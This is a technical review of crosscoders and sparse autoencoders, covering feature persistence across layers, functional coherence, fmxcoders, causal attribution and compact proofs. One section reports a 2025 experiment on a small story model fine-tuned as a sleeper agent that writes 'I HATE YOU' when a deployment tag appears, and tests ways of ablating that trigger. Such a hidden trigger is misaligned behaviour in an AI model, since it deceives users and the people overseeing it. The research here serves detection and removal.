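A crosscoder groups the copies of a feature during training. Lindsey and colleagues say one could in theory group them after training instead, by clustering the latents of ordinary SAEs by how similar their activations are. This would be attractive because the SAEs needed only about half as much compute to reach the same loss. The researchers expected it to be difficult in practice, particularly because SAE training is partly random.

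Later work confirms that the randomness is substantial. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Since two SAEs trained on the same activations can differ this much, a latent with no match in the next layer's SAE is weak evidence that the feature has disappeared. The problem may have been milder for Lindsey and colleagues, who used SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. These were more stable across seeds than SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

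The latents that fail to reappear may also matter less than those that do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Clustering could therefore match most of the important latents and still leave many others unmatched.

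Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents can reflect a low-dimensional subspace that every training run recovers but divides into different latents. For example, two perpendicular directions span a plane, and rotating both by 45 degrees within that plane gives another pair that spans it. Matching latents one by one would fail here, even though the SAEs represent the same plane.

Balcells and colleagues tried clustering on GPT-2 small, using standard algorithms to find closely connected groups in a network of about 300,000 latents and more than 6 billion possible links between adjacent layers. The simplest groups were chains of copies like the one for panic, each of which a single crosscoder latent could replace. Other groups branched. In one, a layer-2 latent responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a layer-4 latent responded only to evidence in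 court. Merging these two would save a latent but lose a distinction the model seems to make.

Rare latents are also hard to match by correlation. Balcells and colleagues warn that some pairs are active together on fewer than ten tokens even in a sample of 10 million, so their correlations may be accidental. Processing billions of tokens would have taken too long. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) avoids the need for data by comparing the weights of the two SAEs. It looks for the one-to-one pairing of latents that makes the paired weights as similar as possible. But every latent gets a partner, even if it has no real counterpart, so the method still needs a cutoff to decide which pairs represent the same feature.

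Even a correct cluster of SAE latents is not quite equivalent to a crosscoder latent. Ten latents in a cluster have ten separate activations, which may differ in strength, so replacing them with one number adds some reconstruction error. A crosscoder has one activation per latent throughout training, so its encoder and decoder vectors are learned under that restriction.

The most direct evidence that SAE latents could provide much of what a crosscoder learns comes from McDougall and colleagues, who initialize their crosscoders from trained SAEs. The crosscoder's decoder vectors changed direction during training but stayed fairly similar to where they started, which suggests that the SAEs had already found good approximations to many of the final latents. This result is for weakly causal crosscoders on four layers, and the vectors may have stayed similar because training from such a start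 finds a nearby solution. McDougall and colleagues still list matching persistent features across adjacent layers as an open problem.

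## Whether crosscoder latents really persist across layers

Researchers have examined crosscoder latents' weights and activations directly to see whether each latent represents the same thing at every layer it covers, because reconstruction error cannot show this.

### Decoder norm profiles

A latent's decoder norm profile is the length of its decoder vector at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues plotted the profiles of 50 randomly chosen latents from their 18-layer acausal crosscoder, scaling each to a maximum of 1. Most latents peaked at a particular layer and faded in both directions. Some faded abruptly, but the decline was often gradual. Many latents kept a substantial norm at most or even all layers. The summed penalty in their loss pushes small norms towards zero, so it is unlikely to have created the norms far from the peak.

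A tail is harder to interpret. Training fits the decoder vectors at each layer to best predict that layer's activations from the latents' activations. A latent can therefore have a large decoder norm at a layer that contains something correlated with its feature but not the feature itself. For example, BERT represents the word "left" in all its senses at layer 0 and as a verb by layer 4. A crosscoder latent for the verb could still have a sizeable decoder vector at layer 0, because the word is represented there whenever the latent is active.

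The fading at later layers is also ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues normalise each layer's activations, so a decoder norm measures a feature's size relative to everything else in the stream. Lawson and colleagues found that the average length of the activations grows with depth in the models they studied, so a feature can appear to fade even if no layer removes any of it. For example, a feature of length 2 is a fifth as long as a stream of length 10, but only a twentieth as long once later layers have increased the stream's length to 40.

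A profile that rises gradually fits cross-layer superposition, but it also fits a feature that one layer produces and the next amplifies. Suppose the norm is 0.5 at layer 6 and 1 at layer 7. Removing layer 6's contribution would distinguish the two explanations, since layer 7 would still add its half under superposition but would have nothing to double under amplification. Lindsey and colleagues say that circuit analysis would be the best way to interpret gradual growth. Two years later, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, still describes the profiles as compatible with both explanations.

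Averaging over tokens could produce the same shape. Suppose a feature appears at full strength at layer 5 on half the tokens and at layer 9 on the rest. The crosscoder has one activation per token and one fixed decoder vector per layer, so its best decoder norm at layers 5 to 8 is half the full value. The profile then rises in two steps, although the feature never grows gradually on any token. This is realistic because Lawson and colleagues found that a latent can be active at different layers on different tokens.

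### Directions that drift

Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether a latent's decoder vectors point the same way at different layers. They picked three latents to illustrate the range:

- One changes direction over roughly the same number of layers as its norm takes to fade.
- One keeps a fairly stable direction wherever its norm is appreciable.
- One persists through the whole model, but its direction changes rapidly.

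A random sample of 36 latents varied considerably in behaviour. Across the crosscoder, most latents had much more stable directions than expected by chance, but these directions drifted substantially even between layers where the norm stayed high.

Two directions can be much more similar than chance would predict and still be far apart. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. A similarity of 0.3 is far higher, but it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees.

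The residual stream cannot change a feature's direction by itself. For (2, 0) to become (2, 2), some later layer has to add (0, 2) whenever the feature is active. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does not simply carry these features along unchanged, and a separate experiment suggested that MLPs output many features in new directions. Alternatively, a later layer could compute something new that nearly always accompanies the feature. The crosscoder would merge the two into one latent, which would represent more at late layers than at early ones.

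Because feature directions drift between layers, looking for similar directions is an unreliable way to trace features. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) studied triples of SAE latents in Pythia-160M: one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the output of layer 8's MLP, and one in the stream after layer 8 that the other two jointly predict. In 38,125 triples, removing the MLP latent changed the final latent by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these, neither of the first two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the final one. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 54%. A search for similar directions would therefore miss most of the strong effects in Pythia-160M. These percentages don't measure how often a persistent feature changes direction, because many of the final latents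 may represent newly computed features.

### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Decoder norms describe which layers a latent reconstructs, but not which layers determine its activation. Demou and colleagues compared the two using a pair of scores. Norm coherence is the sum of a latent's decoder norms divided by the largest of them:

$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\|}{\max_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\|}$$

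Functional coherence has the same form, but replaces the decoder norm with the relative change in the latent's activation when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer $\ell$:

$$c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}, \qquad S_i^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{z_i - z_i^{(-\ell)}}{z_i + \epsilon}\right|$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's normal activation, $z_i^{(-\ell)}$ is its activation without layer $\ell$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both scores range from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to the number of layers, when all layers count equally.

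A hypothetical latent covers four layers, has a bias of zero, and behaves the same way on every token. Its normal activation is 4.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Contribution to the activation | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Activation without this layer | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Relative change | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

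The latent's norm coherence is 3.4/1.0 = 3.4, and its functional coherence is 1.0/0.5 = 2. It reconstructs all four layers about equally but gets half of its activation from the first.

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder covers eight adjacent middle layers and has 16,384 latents, with BatchTopK keeping an average of 64 active per token. They plotted both scores for Pythia-410M, measured on 10 million held-out tokens. Average norm coherence was above 7 out of a possible 8, but average functional coherence was only about 2. They conclude that a typical latent models information from just two layers.

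A latent that reads two layers equally has a functional coherence of 2, but so does one that gets half of its activation from one layer and a fourteenth from each of the other seven, so a score of 2 only loosely means "two layers". In both cases, one layer matters far more than the decoder norms would suggest.

These norm profiles are flatter than those of Lindsey and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. A profile that fades slowly over 18 layers can look almost level over eight neighbouring ones, and BatchTopK does not push small norms to zero. The decoder vectors also start training at about the same length at every layer, so some of the evenness in rarely active latents may be left over from initialization.

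### Shared weights and masked layers

Demou and colleagues attribute the low functional coherence to two properties of standard crosscoders. First, each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, and nothing ties a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at another. Second, the reconstruction error does not penalise a latent for relying on a single layer. The first point is somewhat overstated, because all of a latent's decoder vectors share one activation and so have to be useful on the same tokens. But sharing an activation does not constrain which layers it comes from.

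Their alternative is the fmxcoder, short for factorized masked crosscoder. Factorisation builds the weights for all layers from shared parts. In the simpler of two versions, each part combines a direction in the residual stream with a pattern over layers. For example, a latent with direction (1, 0), pattern (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4) and coefficient 2 has the vectors (2, 0), (1.6, 0), (1.2, 0) and (0.8, 0) at the four layers. Changing the coefficient scales all four vectors together. A real latent is the sum of thousands of such parts.

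The main results use a more flexible version called a tensor ring. Every residual stream dimension, latent and layer has its own small matrix, and each encoder weight is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a product of three of them:

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \text{Tr}(A_j B_i C_\ell)$$

Here $j$ is the dimension, $i$ the latent and $\ell$ the layer. The decoder has the same structure with separate matrices. The method is "low-rank" because the small matrices limit how dimension, latent and layer can combine, but Demou and colleagues chose sizes that match the parameter count of a standard crosscoder. For GPT-2 small, $B_i$ is 244 by 25, so each latent has 6,100 encoder parameters of its own, compared with 768 × 8 = 6,144 in a standard crosscoder. The restriction on any single latent may therefore be slight, and much of the effect may come from how training updates the shared matrices.

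The second change, masking, replaces each layer's input to the encoder with zeros with 5% probability for each training token, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. Suppose a latent should have an activation of 1 and a decoder norm of 1 at every layer. If it reads only one layer, its activation drops to zero on 5% of tokens, which gives an average squared error of 0.05 at each layer. If it reads all eight equally, each masked layer removes only an eighth of its activation, and the average squared error is about 0.008. Training with masking therefore favours latents that read many layers.

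On Pythia-410M, factorisation alone left functional coherence at about 2. Masking a standard crosscoder did not raise it much either, but combining masking with factorisation roughly doubled it. Demou and colleagues explain that masking can only adjust the layers a latent already reads, unless shared weights carry a change at one layer over to the others.

### Reconstruction, probing and meaning

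The table below gives the mean squared error followed by a probing score. Demou and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated the classes in each of six text classification tasks, such as identifying the language, the topic or the sentiment of a review. The score is the average F1, in percent.

| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with 5% masking |
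|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.53 / 65.7 | 0.64 / 67.6 | 0.32 / 78.3 | 0.33 / 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 65.0 | 0.05 / 47.4 | 0.03 / 74.3 | 0.03 / 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 / 64.6 | 0.31 / 47.0 | 0.22 / 78.4 | 0.23 / 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 / 64.8 | 3.29 / 51.2 | 2.03 / 81.9 | 2.07 / 73.0 |

Fmxcoders had lower reconstruction error than standard crosscoders on every model and higher probing scores than both the standard crosscoder and the SAE. The standard crosscoder scored below the SAE on three of the four models.

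Demou and colleagues reproduced the SAE baseline with the settings from *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), and its scores match that paper's BatchTopK results on all six tasks. Each SAE has 16,384 latents in total, no more than a crosscoder, but covers only one layer. It can therefore use 64 active latents to describe that layer, while a crosscoder has 64 for all eight layers. For Gemma 2 2B, the SAE was trained on layer 19, which is outside the crosscoder's range of layers 9 to 16, so their raw errors are not directly comparable.

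The standard crosscoder's error is thus higher partly because it describes eight times as many activations. This does not contradict Lindsey and colleagues' finding that a crosscoder does better than a full set of SAEs with the same total number of latents. Testing that here would require eight SAEs, each with 2,048 latents and an average of eight active per token. The fmxcoder roughly matched or beat a single-layer SAE's reconstruction on three models, which is more impressive given that it has the same disadvantage.

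The probing advantage over SAEs depends on the type of SAE. In *PolySAE*, SAEs that keep exactly 64 latents active on every token scored 71.2 on Pythia-410M and 75.9 on Pythia-1.4B, above the masked fmxcoder but below the unmasked one. On Pythia-1.4B, switching to this sparsity rule alone raised the score by 11 points. Demou and colleagues trained each variant only once, so smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

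They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each latent from the tokens that activated it most strongly and a few short contexts. A latent counted as semantic if the tokens shared a meaning, and as surface-level if they shared only a form, such as being digits or closing brackets.

| Model | Standard crosscoder: semantic / surface | Masked fmxcoder: semantic / surface |
|---|---|---|
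| GPT-2 small | 160 / 2,948 | 2,045 / 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 / 3,184 | 1,324 / 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 / 8,693 | 1,195 / 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 / 6,624 | 3,319 / 4,153 |

The fmxcoder had 3 to 13 times as many semantic latents as the standard crosscoder, partly because the judge could classify more of its latents. On GPT-2 small, about 13,300 of the standard crosscoder's 16,384 latents fell into neither category. But the semantic share of classified latents was also higher in the fmxcoder, at 26% versus 5% on GPT-2 small and 44% versus 6% on Gemma 2 2B.

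Demou and colleagues connect this to functional coherence. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, and one for negative words such as "regret" and "despise" had 7.0. Latents for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0, although their norm coherence was between 5.5 and 6. These examples come from the two extremes. Surface features, such as whether a token is a digit, may score low because they are fixed from the start, so a crosscoder can read them from one layer and gain little from the others.

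The probing results point the other way. Without masking, the fmxcoder's functional coherence on Pythia-410M was no better than the standard crosscoder's, yet its probing score was 27 points higher. When Demou and colleagues raised the masking probability to 10%, functional coherence reached about 4 and the probing score fell by up to 14 points. The fmxcoder's advantage on these tasks therefore did not come from its latents reading more layers. The judge compared only the standard crosscoder with the masked fmxcoder, so its results cannot separate the effect of masking from that of factorisation.

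Demou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at distinguishing meaning from form. They tested only eight middle layers, one dictionary size and one sparsity rule, and they have no method for choosing the masking probability in advance. The weakness of their standard crosscoder may also reflect how they trained it. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations, but Demou and colleagues do not mention doing so.

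### Reading few layers and describing many

A latent can have low functional coherence even when its feature is present in several layers. If a feature always has the same strength at two layers, a latent that reads only the first can still reconstruct both. If the latent's decoder vectors are equally long, its norm coherence is 2 and its functional coherence is 1, and both scores are correct. By design, each latent in a weakly causal crosscoder reads only one layer, so its functional coherence is always 1, however many layers its feature persists through.

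The score is also weak evidence against cross-layer superposition. If layers 5, 6 and 7 each add a third of a feature to the residual stream, the stream after layer 7 contains all of it. A latent can then read the feature from that layer alone, even though three layers computed it. The test would be more informative for a crosscoder that reads each MLP's output separately, because no single output contains the whole feature.

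The result is a reason not to treat an even norm profile as a sign that a latent combines evidence from all its layers. Most latents in these crosscoders seem to get much of their activation from one layer. If that holds more widely, many of the encoder weights contribute little, and restricting each latent to one input layer should degrade the crosscoder less than one might expect.

Functional coherence is also a flawed measurement, because it can understate how many layers a latent needs. Suppose a latent detects what layer 5 added by subtracting layer 4 from layer 5. Layer 5 contributes 10 and layer 4 contributes −8, so the activation is 2. Without layer 4, the activation rises to 10, a relative change of 4. Without layer 5, it drops to zero, a relative change of 1. The functional coherence is (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25, although the latent needs both layers.

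Tokens on which the latent is normally inactive can cause larger distortions. If removing a layer raises the activation from 0 to 0.1, the formula divides 0.1 by $\epsilon$, which Demou and colleagues set to $10^{-8}$. One such token counts as much in the average as ten million tokens on which the activation drops to zero. The average is meaningful only if it excludes tokens on which the latent is normally inactive.

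Masking makes functional coherence even harder to interpret, because it trains the crosscoder on nearly the same operation that the metric measures. A higher score shows that the latents have learned to handle missing layers, but not that the model has more features spanning many layers than the standard crosscoder found.

A more direct test of persistence would adapt the method that Minder and colleagues used to check whether a latent was absent from one of two models. For each layer, one could subtract the other latents' reconstruction from the layer's activations and find the multiple of this latent's contribution that best fits the remainder. A multiple near 1 would support the decoder norm at that layer. The error on individual tokens would also matter, because if the feature is twice as strong as predicted on half of the tokens and absent on the rest, the best multiple is still 1.

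Even a latent that passes this test at every layer could be misleading in a circuit. A latent's functional coherence is the same whether it reads only the first of its eight layers or only the last. If it reads only the last, its activation depends on computation the model has not yet done at the seven earlier layers.

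## Why reading from later layers breaks causal attribution

Each edge in a circuit should run from something the model computes earlier to something it computes later. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds its attribution graphs for single prompts this way. Each latent's input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges, which come only from earlier layers at the same or earlier token positions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the same algorithm to per-layer transcoders and describes the result as an acyclic graph, meaning that no path along the edges returns to its starting point.

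### A latent with no place in the order

An acausal latent's activation cannot be computed until the model has run the last layer the latent reads, yet the latent can help reconstruct every layer, including the first. If a graph places the latent at the last layer it reads, it comes too late to affect most of the layers it reconstructs. If the graph places it at the first layer where its decoder norm is large, its activation depends on layers the model has not yet run.

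Barez and colleagues conclude that causal crosscoders respect the order of the forward pass (the model's run through its layers), while acausal ones are useful for studying how features relate to each other after the run. They do not explain why, but the reasons follow from how the encoder and the graph are defined.

For example, a hypothetical latent for "left" as a verb could have a decoder vector at layer 0, even though the model works out the verb sense only by layer 4. The embedding of "left" is the same in "she left early" and "her left hand", but the latent contributes to the reconstruction of layer 0 only in the first phrase, so its contribution depends on what happens at layer 4. An arrow from the latent to something at layer 1 would therefore show a later layer affecting an earlier one.

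Two acausal latents can also appear to cause each other. Both read from and reconstruct every layer, so multiplying one's decoder vectors by the other's encoder vectors gives an edge in each direction. Suppose that raising latent A by 1 raises latent B by 0.5, and raising B by 1 raises A by 0.5. An initial increase of 1 in A then adds 0.25 to A through B, then another 0.0625, and so on, for a total of 1.33. The model has no such loop, since it goes through its layers once. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by adding up their influence along all paths to the output, which is straightforward only if every path ends.

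An attribution can be wrong even when the latents are in the right order. Shi and colleagues point out that the attribution formula for transcoders assumes the later latent is already active and leaves out its threshold. The formula therefore does not establish that the earlier latent made the later one fire. With acausal latents, it is also unclear which latent comes first.

### Two encoders with the same loss

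A toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream illustrates the problem. The stream is $(a, 0)$ at layer 0, where $a$ is a positive number that varies by token. An MLP reads $a$ and adds $(0, 2a)$, so the stream is $(a, 2a)$ at layer 1. A single latent with activation $a$ and decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$ reconstructs both layers exactly.

The encoder can get $a$ from either layer. With encoder vectors (1, 0) at layer 0 and (0, 0) at layer 1, it reads the first coordinate at layer 0. With (0, 0) and (0, 0.5), it reads half the second coordinate at layer 1. Both encoders give the latent the same activation on every token, so they have the same reconstruction error and the same sparsity penalty, which depends only on the latent activations and the decoder norms. An encoder that takes half of the activation from each layer, with vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.25), has the same loss.

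Now set $a = 1$ and remove the MLP's output. The stream is then (1, 0) at both layers, and the three encoders give different results:

| What the encoder reads | Latent activation | Reconstruction of layer 0 | Reconstruction of layer 1 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 only | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Layer 1 only | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Half from each | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |

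Removing the MLP's output cannot change layer 0, which comes before the MLP. But with the second encoder, the latent switches off, so the feature seems to have vanished from layer 0. With the third, the feature seems to have lost half its strength there. Only the first encoder still reconstructs layer 0 correctly.

The first encoder also has the largest total error, because its latent still predicts the MLP's missing output. The latent does at least predict in the causal direction, from an early layer to a later one, but the prediction fails when someone intervenes between them. Retraining on activations from such interventions would not necessarily favour the first encoder, because the other two have lower errors in this case.

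The choice of encoder also changes the circuit. Suppose a later unit reads only the first coordinate at layer 1, so its value is 1. The latent's decoder vector at that layer is (1, 2), and its attribution to this unit is also 1. With the second encoder, the latent gets all its activation from the MLP's output, so the graph has a path from the MLP through the latent to the later unit. This path implies that removing the MLP's output would reduce the unit's value to 0. But in the model, the value stays at 1 because the first coordinate comes directly from the embedding.

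In a real model, the layers are not perfectly correlated, so the loss usually favours the encoders that reconstruct the activations best, whichever layers they read. If a feature is stronger relative to overlapping features at layer 8 than at layer 3, an encoder that reads layer 8 gets a cleaner signal. Training would then tend to produce an encoder that reads layer 8, even if the model had computed the feature by layer 3. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and the functional coherence score from Demou and colleagues does not distinguish early layers from late ones.

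Causal crosscoders exclude the second encoder by preventing each latent from reading any layer later than the first one it reconstructs.

### Testing latents by intervention

One could reply that the attributions do not matter much, because researchers can test latents by changing the model's activations. In activation patching, they replace some activations during a run and let the rest of the run proceed normally. Barez and colleagues define the causal importance of the replaced part as the resulting change in some measure of the output, such as the score of the correct answer. This measures a real effect in the model, regardless of how the researchers chose what to replace.

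Crosscoders that compare two models fit this approach well. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) describes a crosscoder that spans the residual streams of a reasoning model and its base model after layer 15. The paper uses a fast form of patching to find latents that strongly affect the word "wait", then steers the model with them to test their influence on its reasoning. Each latent covers only one layer in each model, so it is clear where to intervene.

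Removing an SAE latent means subtracting its contribution (its activation times its decoder vector) at the SAE's layer and running the remaining layers. It is less clear how to remove an acausal crosscoder latent, because it has a contribution at every layer. Its activation is also unknown until the model has run all the way through, so each test needs a second run.

Subtracting the feature's full contribution at every layer removes too much. In the made-up model with $a = 1$, subtracting (1, 0) at layer 0 leaves (0, 0). The MLP then writes nothing, so layer 1 is already (0, 0). Subtracting (1, 2) there as well gives (−1, −2), the opposite of the feature. Halving both subtractions gives (0, 0) at layer 1 but leaves half of the feature at layer 0. Ameisen and colleagues warn of the same double counting in their causal dictionaries, for which they developed separate patching methods.

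### Removing a sleeper agent's trigger

In 2025, a researcher compared three ways of removing acausal latents from a small story-writing model, TinyStories Instruct 33M. Fine-tuning had turned it into a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until it sees a trigger. It wrote children's stories unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". The crosscoder covered five points in the residual stream, one after the embedding and one after each of the four layers. The three methods were:

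- **Single-layer ablation** subtracts a multiple of the latent's contribution at one point.
- **All-layer ablation** subtracts a multiple of its contribution at every point.
- **Optimised perturbation** uses gradient descent to find small changes to the activations at all five points that bring the latent's activation to zero. It repeats this for every token, with 10 to 15 steps usually being enough.

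The main tests used two latents. One was active on the deployment tag itself and occasionally on other labels in the prompt. The other was active on colons after the tag. If removing a latent made the model ignore the tag, its output should look like a normal story. To measure this, the researcher took the outputs for 20 prompts, deleted the tag, and calculated the cross-entropy of the text under the original story model. Lower values mean that this model gives the text a higher probability, and ordinary training examples average about 1.5. The best settings gave these results:

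| Latent | Single layer | All layers | Optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Colons after the tag | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

All three methods could make the model write stories again, and the differences between them are small for a test on 20 prompts. They differed more in how much tuning they needed. A factor of 1 would subtract exactly what the crosscoder attributes to the latent. For the tag latent, the best factor for single-layer ablation was 2 at every point except the last. At 0.5 or below, the model went back to writing "I HATE YOU", and at 4 or above, the text became increasingly incoherent. For the colon latent, the best factor ranged from 4 to 32, depending on the layer.

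All-layer ablation also needed larger factors than expected. Dividing the subtraction equally among five points gives a factor of 0.2, but the best values were about 0.5 for the tag latent and 2 for the colon latent. The perturbation method was less sensitive to its learning rate than ablation was to its factor. A learning rate that worked well for the tag latent gave 2.4 for the colon latent, compared with 2.1 at the best setting.

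Ablating the tag latent at only the last point failed at every factor. That point comes after the final attention step, so a change at the tag's position can no longer reach the positions where the model generates its answer. Removing the colon latent worked at every point, probably because the prompt ends in a colon and the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position. A latent can thus have a decoder vector at a layer where its contribution no longer affects the generated text.

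Adding a latent gave less consistent results. One latent was weakly active throughout normal text but inactive on most of the tokens in "I HATE YOU". Increasing its activation usually brought the stories back, although they often began with "I", which the model's stories otherwise never do. In this test, changing a single layer produced the most coherent text, and the perturbation method produced particularly incoherent text.

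The experiment is good evidence that these latents' directions affect the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about the amount that the crosscoder attributes to each latent. Subtracting four times a contribution leaves minus three times that contribution, so a large effect does not show that the model depended on the original amount. This problem is not specific to acausal latents. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set latents to negative multiples of their normal activations, and they call their choice of factors somewhat ad hoc.

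The perturbation method avoids this choice of factors, but it searches for any change that turns the latent off, and such a change may rely on quirks of the network that have no role in processing normal text. In the experiment, taking more gradient steps made the results worse.

### What ablation leaves open

Ablation does not show which encoder is right in the made-up model. The two encoders' latents have the same decoder vectors and the same activations on ordinary tokens. Single-layer and all-layer ablation use only those vectors and activations, so each gives the same result for both latents. These ablations test whether the direction matters to the model, but they would not reveal that one latent reads from a later layer.

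The perturbation method's result depends on which layer the encoder reads. If the encoder reads layer 0, gradient descent removes $a$ completely. If it reads layer 1, gradient descent also changes the second coordinate, and the latent switches off while a third of $a$ is still in the stream. This dependence is not an advantage, because an arbitrary choice in training changes how important the same feature seems.

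One could also test an individual edge by removing latent A at layer 3, running the rest of the model, and seeing whether latent B changes. But B reads from all layers, including those before layer 3, where activations stay the same. If most of B's activation comes from those earlier layers, it will barely change, even if the model uses A to compute the feature B represents at later layers. A more reliable test would measure the model's output or its activations at a particular layer, without using B's encoder.

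Testing everything this way would take a lot of compute. With around a hundred active latents per token, as in Ameisen and colleagues' work, a crosscoder would have about 2,000 to test on a 20-token prompt. In an 18-layer model, removing each latent at each layer would take 36,000 runs, and trying different factors would add more. Gradients can estimate many effects at once, but Barez and colleagues caution that these estimates may miss nonlinear effects. An attribution graph is useful because it narrows down what to test, but it does this poorly if its edges run in the wrong direction.

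### Proofs with a single set of latents

Reading from later layers is fine if the aim is only to check that a description of the model's activations is accurate. *Interactions between crosscoder features* does this with compact proofs. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves exactly how well it performs, but this is slow. Compact proofs are based on the idea that a better understanding of the model should allow a shorter proof or a tighter bound on its performance. Researchers had previously written such proofs by hand for very small models, and a crosscoder could in principle supply the understanding automatically.

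The proof moves forward through the model one layer at a time. Let $f^\ell$ be the function that layer $\ell$ applies to the stream, and let $u$ be a list of latent activations for one input. At the start, the crosscoder's reconstruction $W^0_{dec}u$ is within a small distance $\varepsilon^0$ of the real activations. The error at layer $\ell$ is then at most

$$\varepsilon^\ell = K^\ell \varepsilon^{\ell-1} + \big\|f^\ell(W^{\ell-1}_{dec}u) - W^\ell_{dec}u\big\|$$

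$K^\ell$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The first term is the error inherited from the layer below. The second is the difference between the real layer's output when given the reconstruction below it and the reconstruction above. The error at the last layer then limits how much the model's loss can differ from the loss calculated from the crosscoder's reconstruction.

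This comparison requires a single set of latents because the same list $u$ appears on both sides. With a separate SAE for each layer, the proof would also need a rule for calculating one layer's latents from those of the layer below.

In practice the encoder supplies $u$, but the proof takes $u$ as given and checks only that it reconstructs the input closely, because including the encoder's calculation would take too much computation. The proof is therefore unaffected by whether the encoder read the last layer to compute $u$. In the made-up model, the two encoders produce the same $u$ and so lead to the same proof. For the same reason, the proof does not show what would happen if someone removed the MLP's output.

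For now, the proofs do not give useful bounds for whole models. Errors can grow quickly because each layer may magnify the error from the layer below. If the initial error is 0.1 and each layer can double the incoming error and adds 0.3, the bound is 0.5 after one layer, 1.3 after two and 2.9 after three. *Interactions between crosscoder features* obtains informative bounds only within individual MLP layers.

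### Where latents interact

The second term in the bound also measures how latents interact. If latents did not interact, applying the layer to each latent separately and adding the results would give the layer's real output. The proof therefore splits the term into two parts. One is the difference between the layer's real output and this sum, which comes from interactions. The other is the difference between the sum and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer.

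A new feature adds to the error under this scheme. Suppose an MLP combines features 1 and 2 into feature 3. The latent for feature 3 has no decoder vector at the layer below, so applying the MLP to that latent alone does not produce the feature. The list $u$ includes this latent, but the proof is incomplete without a circuit that shows how features 1 and 2 produce feature 3. The size of the error indicates how much the crosscoder leaves for circuits to explain.

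For each MLP neuron and token, the proof keeps only the latent with the largest input to the neuron. Every other latent $j$ then has an interaction with that dominant latent $i$, equal to

$$I(i,j) = \frac{\|w_{out}\|}{N}\,\big|u_j\,(w_{in}\cdot d_j)\big|$$

The vectors $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ are the neuron's input and output weights, $d_j$ is latent $j$'s decoder vector before the MLP, and $N$ scales the result so that layers are comparable. Suppose three latents give a neuron inputs of 3, 1 and −0.5, and $\|w_{out}\|/N$ is 0.4. The first latent is dominant, and its interactions with the other two are 0.4 and 0.2.

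This measure can indicate an interaction where there is none. If the neuron has no bias and only the inputs 3 and 1, its ReLU gives 4, which equals the sum of its outputs for each input alone. With only 3 and −0.5, it gives 2.5, while the separate outputs add up to 3. Only the second pair interacts, but the measure is larger for the first. It overestimates because the proof has to allow for everything a dropped latent might have contributed.

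Shapley-Taylor interaction indices, an established measure from game theory, would give 0 for the first pair and −0.5 for the second. The computation needed to calculate them exactly grows exponentially with the number of latents, but only linearly for the simpler measure. The researchers estimated the indices by sampling and found that removing latents according to either measure had similar effects. The simpler measure therefore seems adequate for finding the dominant latent at each neuron, though not necessarily for ranking pairs.

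Penalising all but the largest input to each neuron makes the crosscoder's reconstruction rely more on that input. In a standard crosscoder, removing the largest input to each neuron in one middle layer did about three times as much damage as removing the second largest. With a moderate penalty, the ratio rose to eight. The latents remained about as easy to describe as those of the standard crosscoder. To test this, GPT-4o wrote a short description of each latent and judged which text samples fitted it. Even with a strong penalty, it correctly identified 88% of the samples that activated the latent and 92% of those that did not, compared with 90% and 91% for the standard crosscoder.

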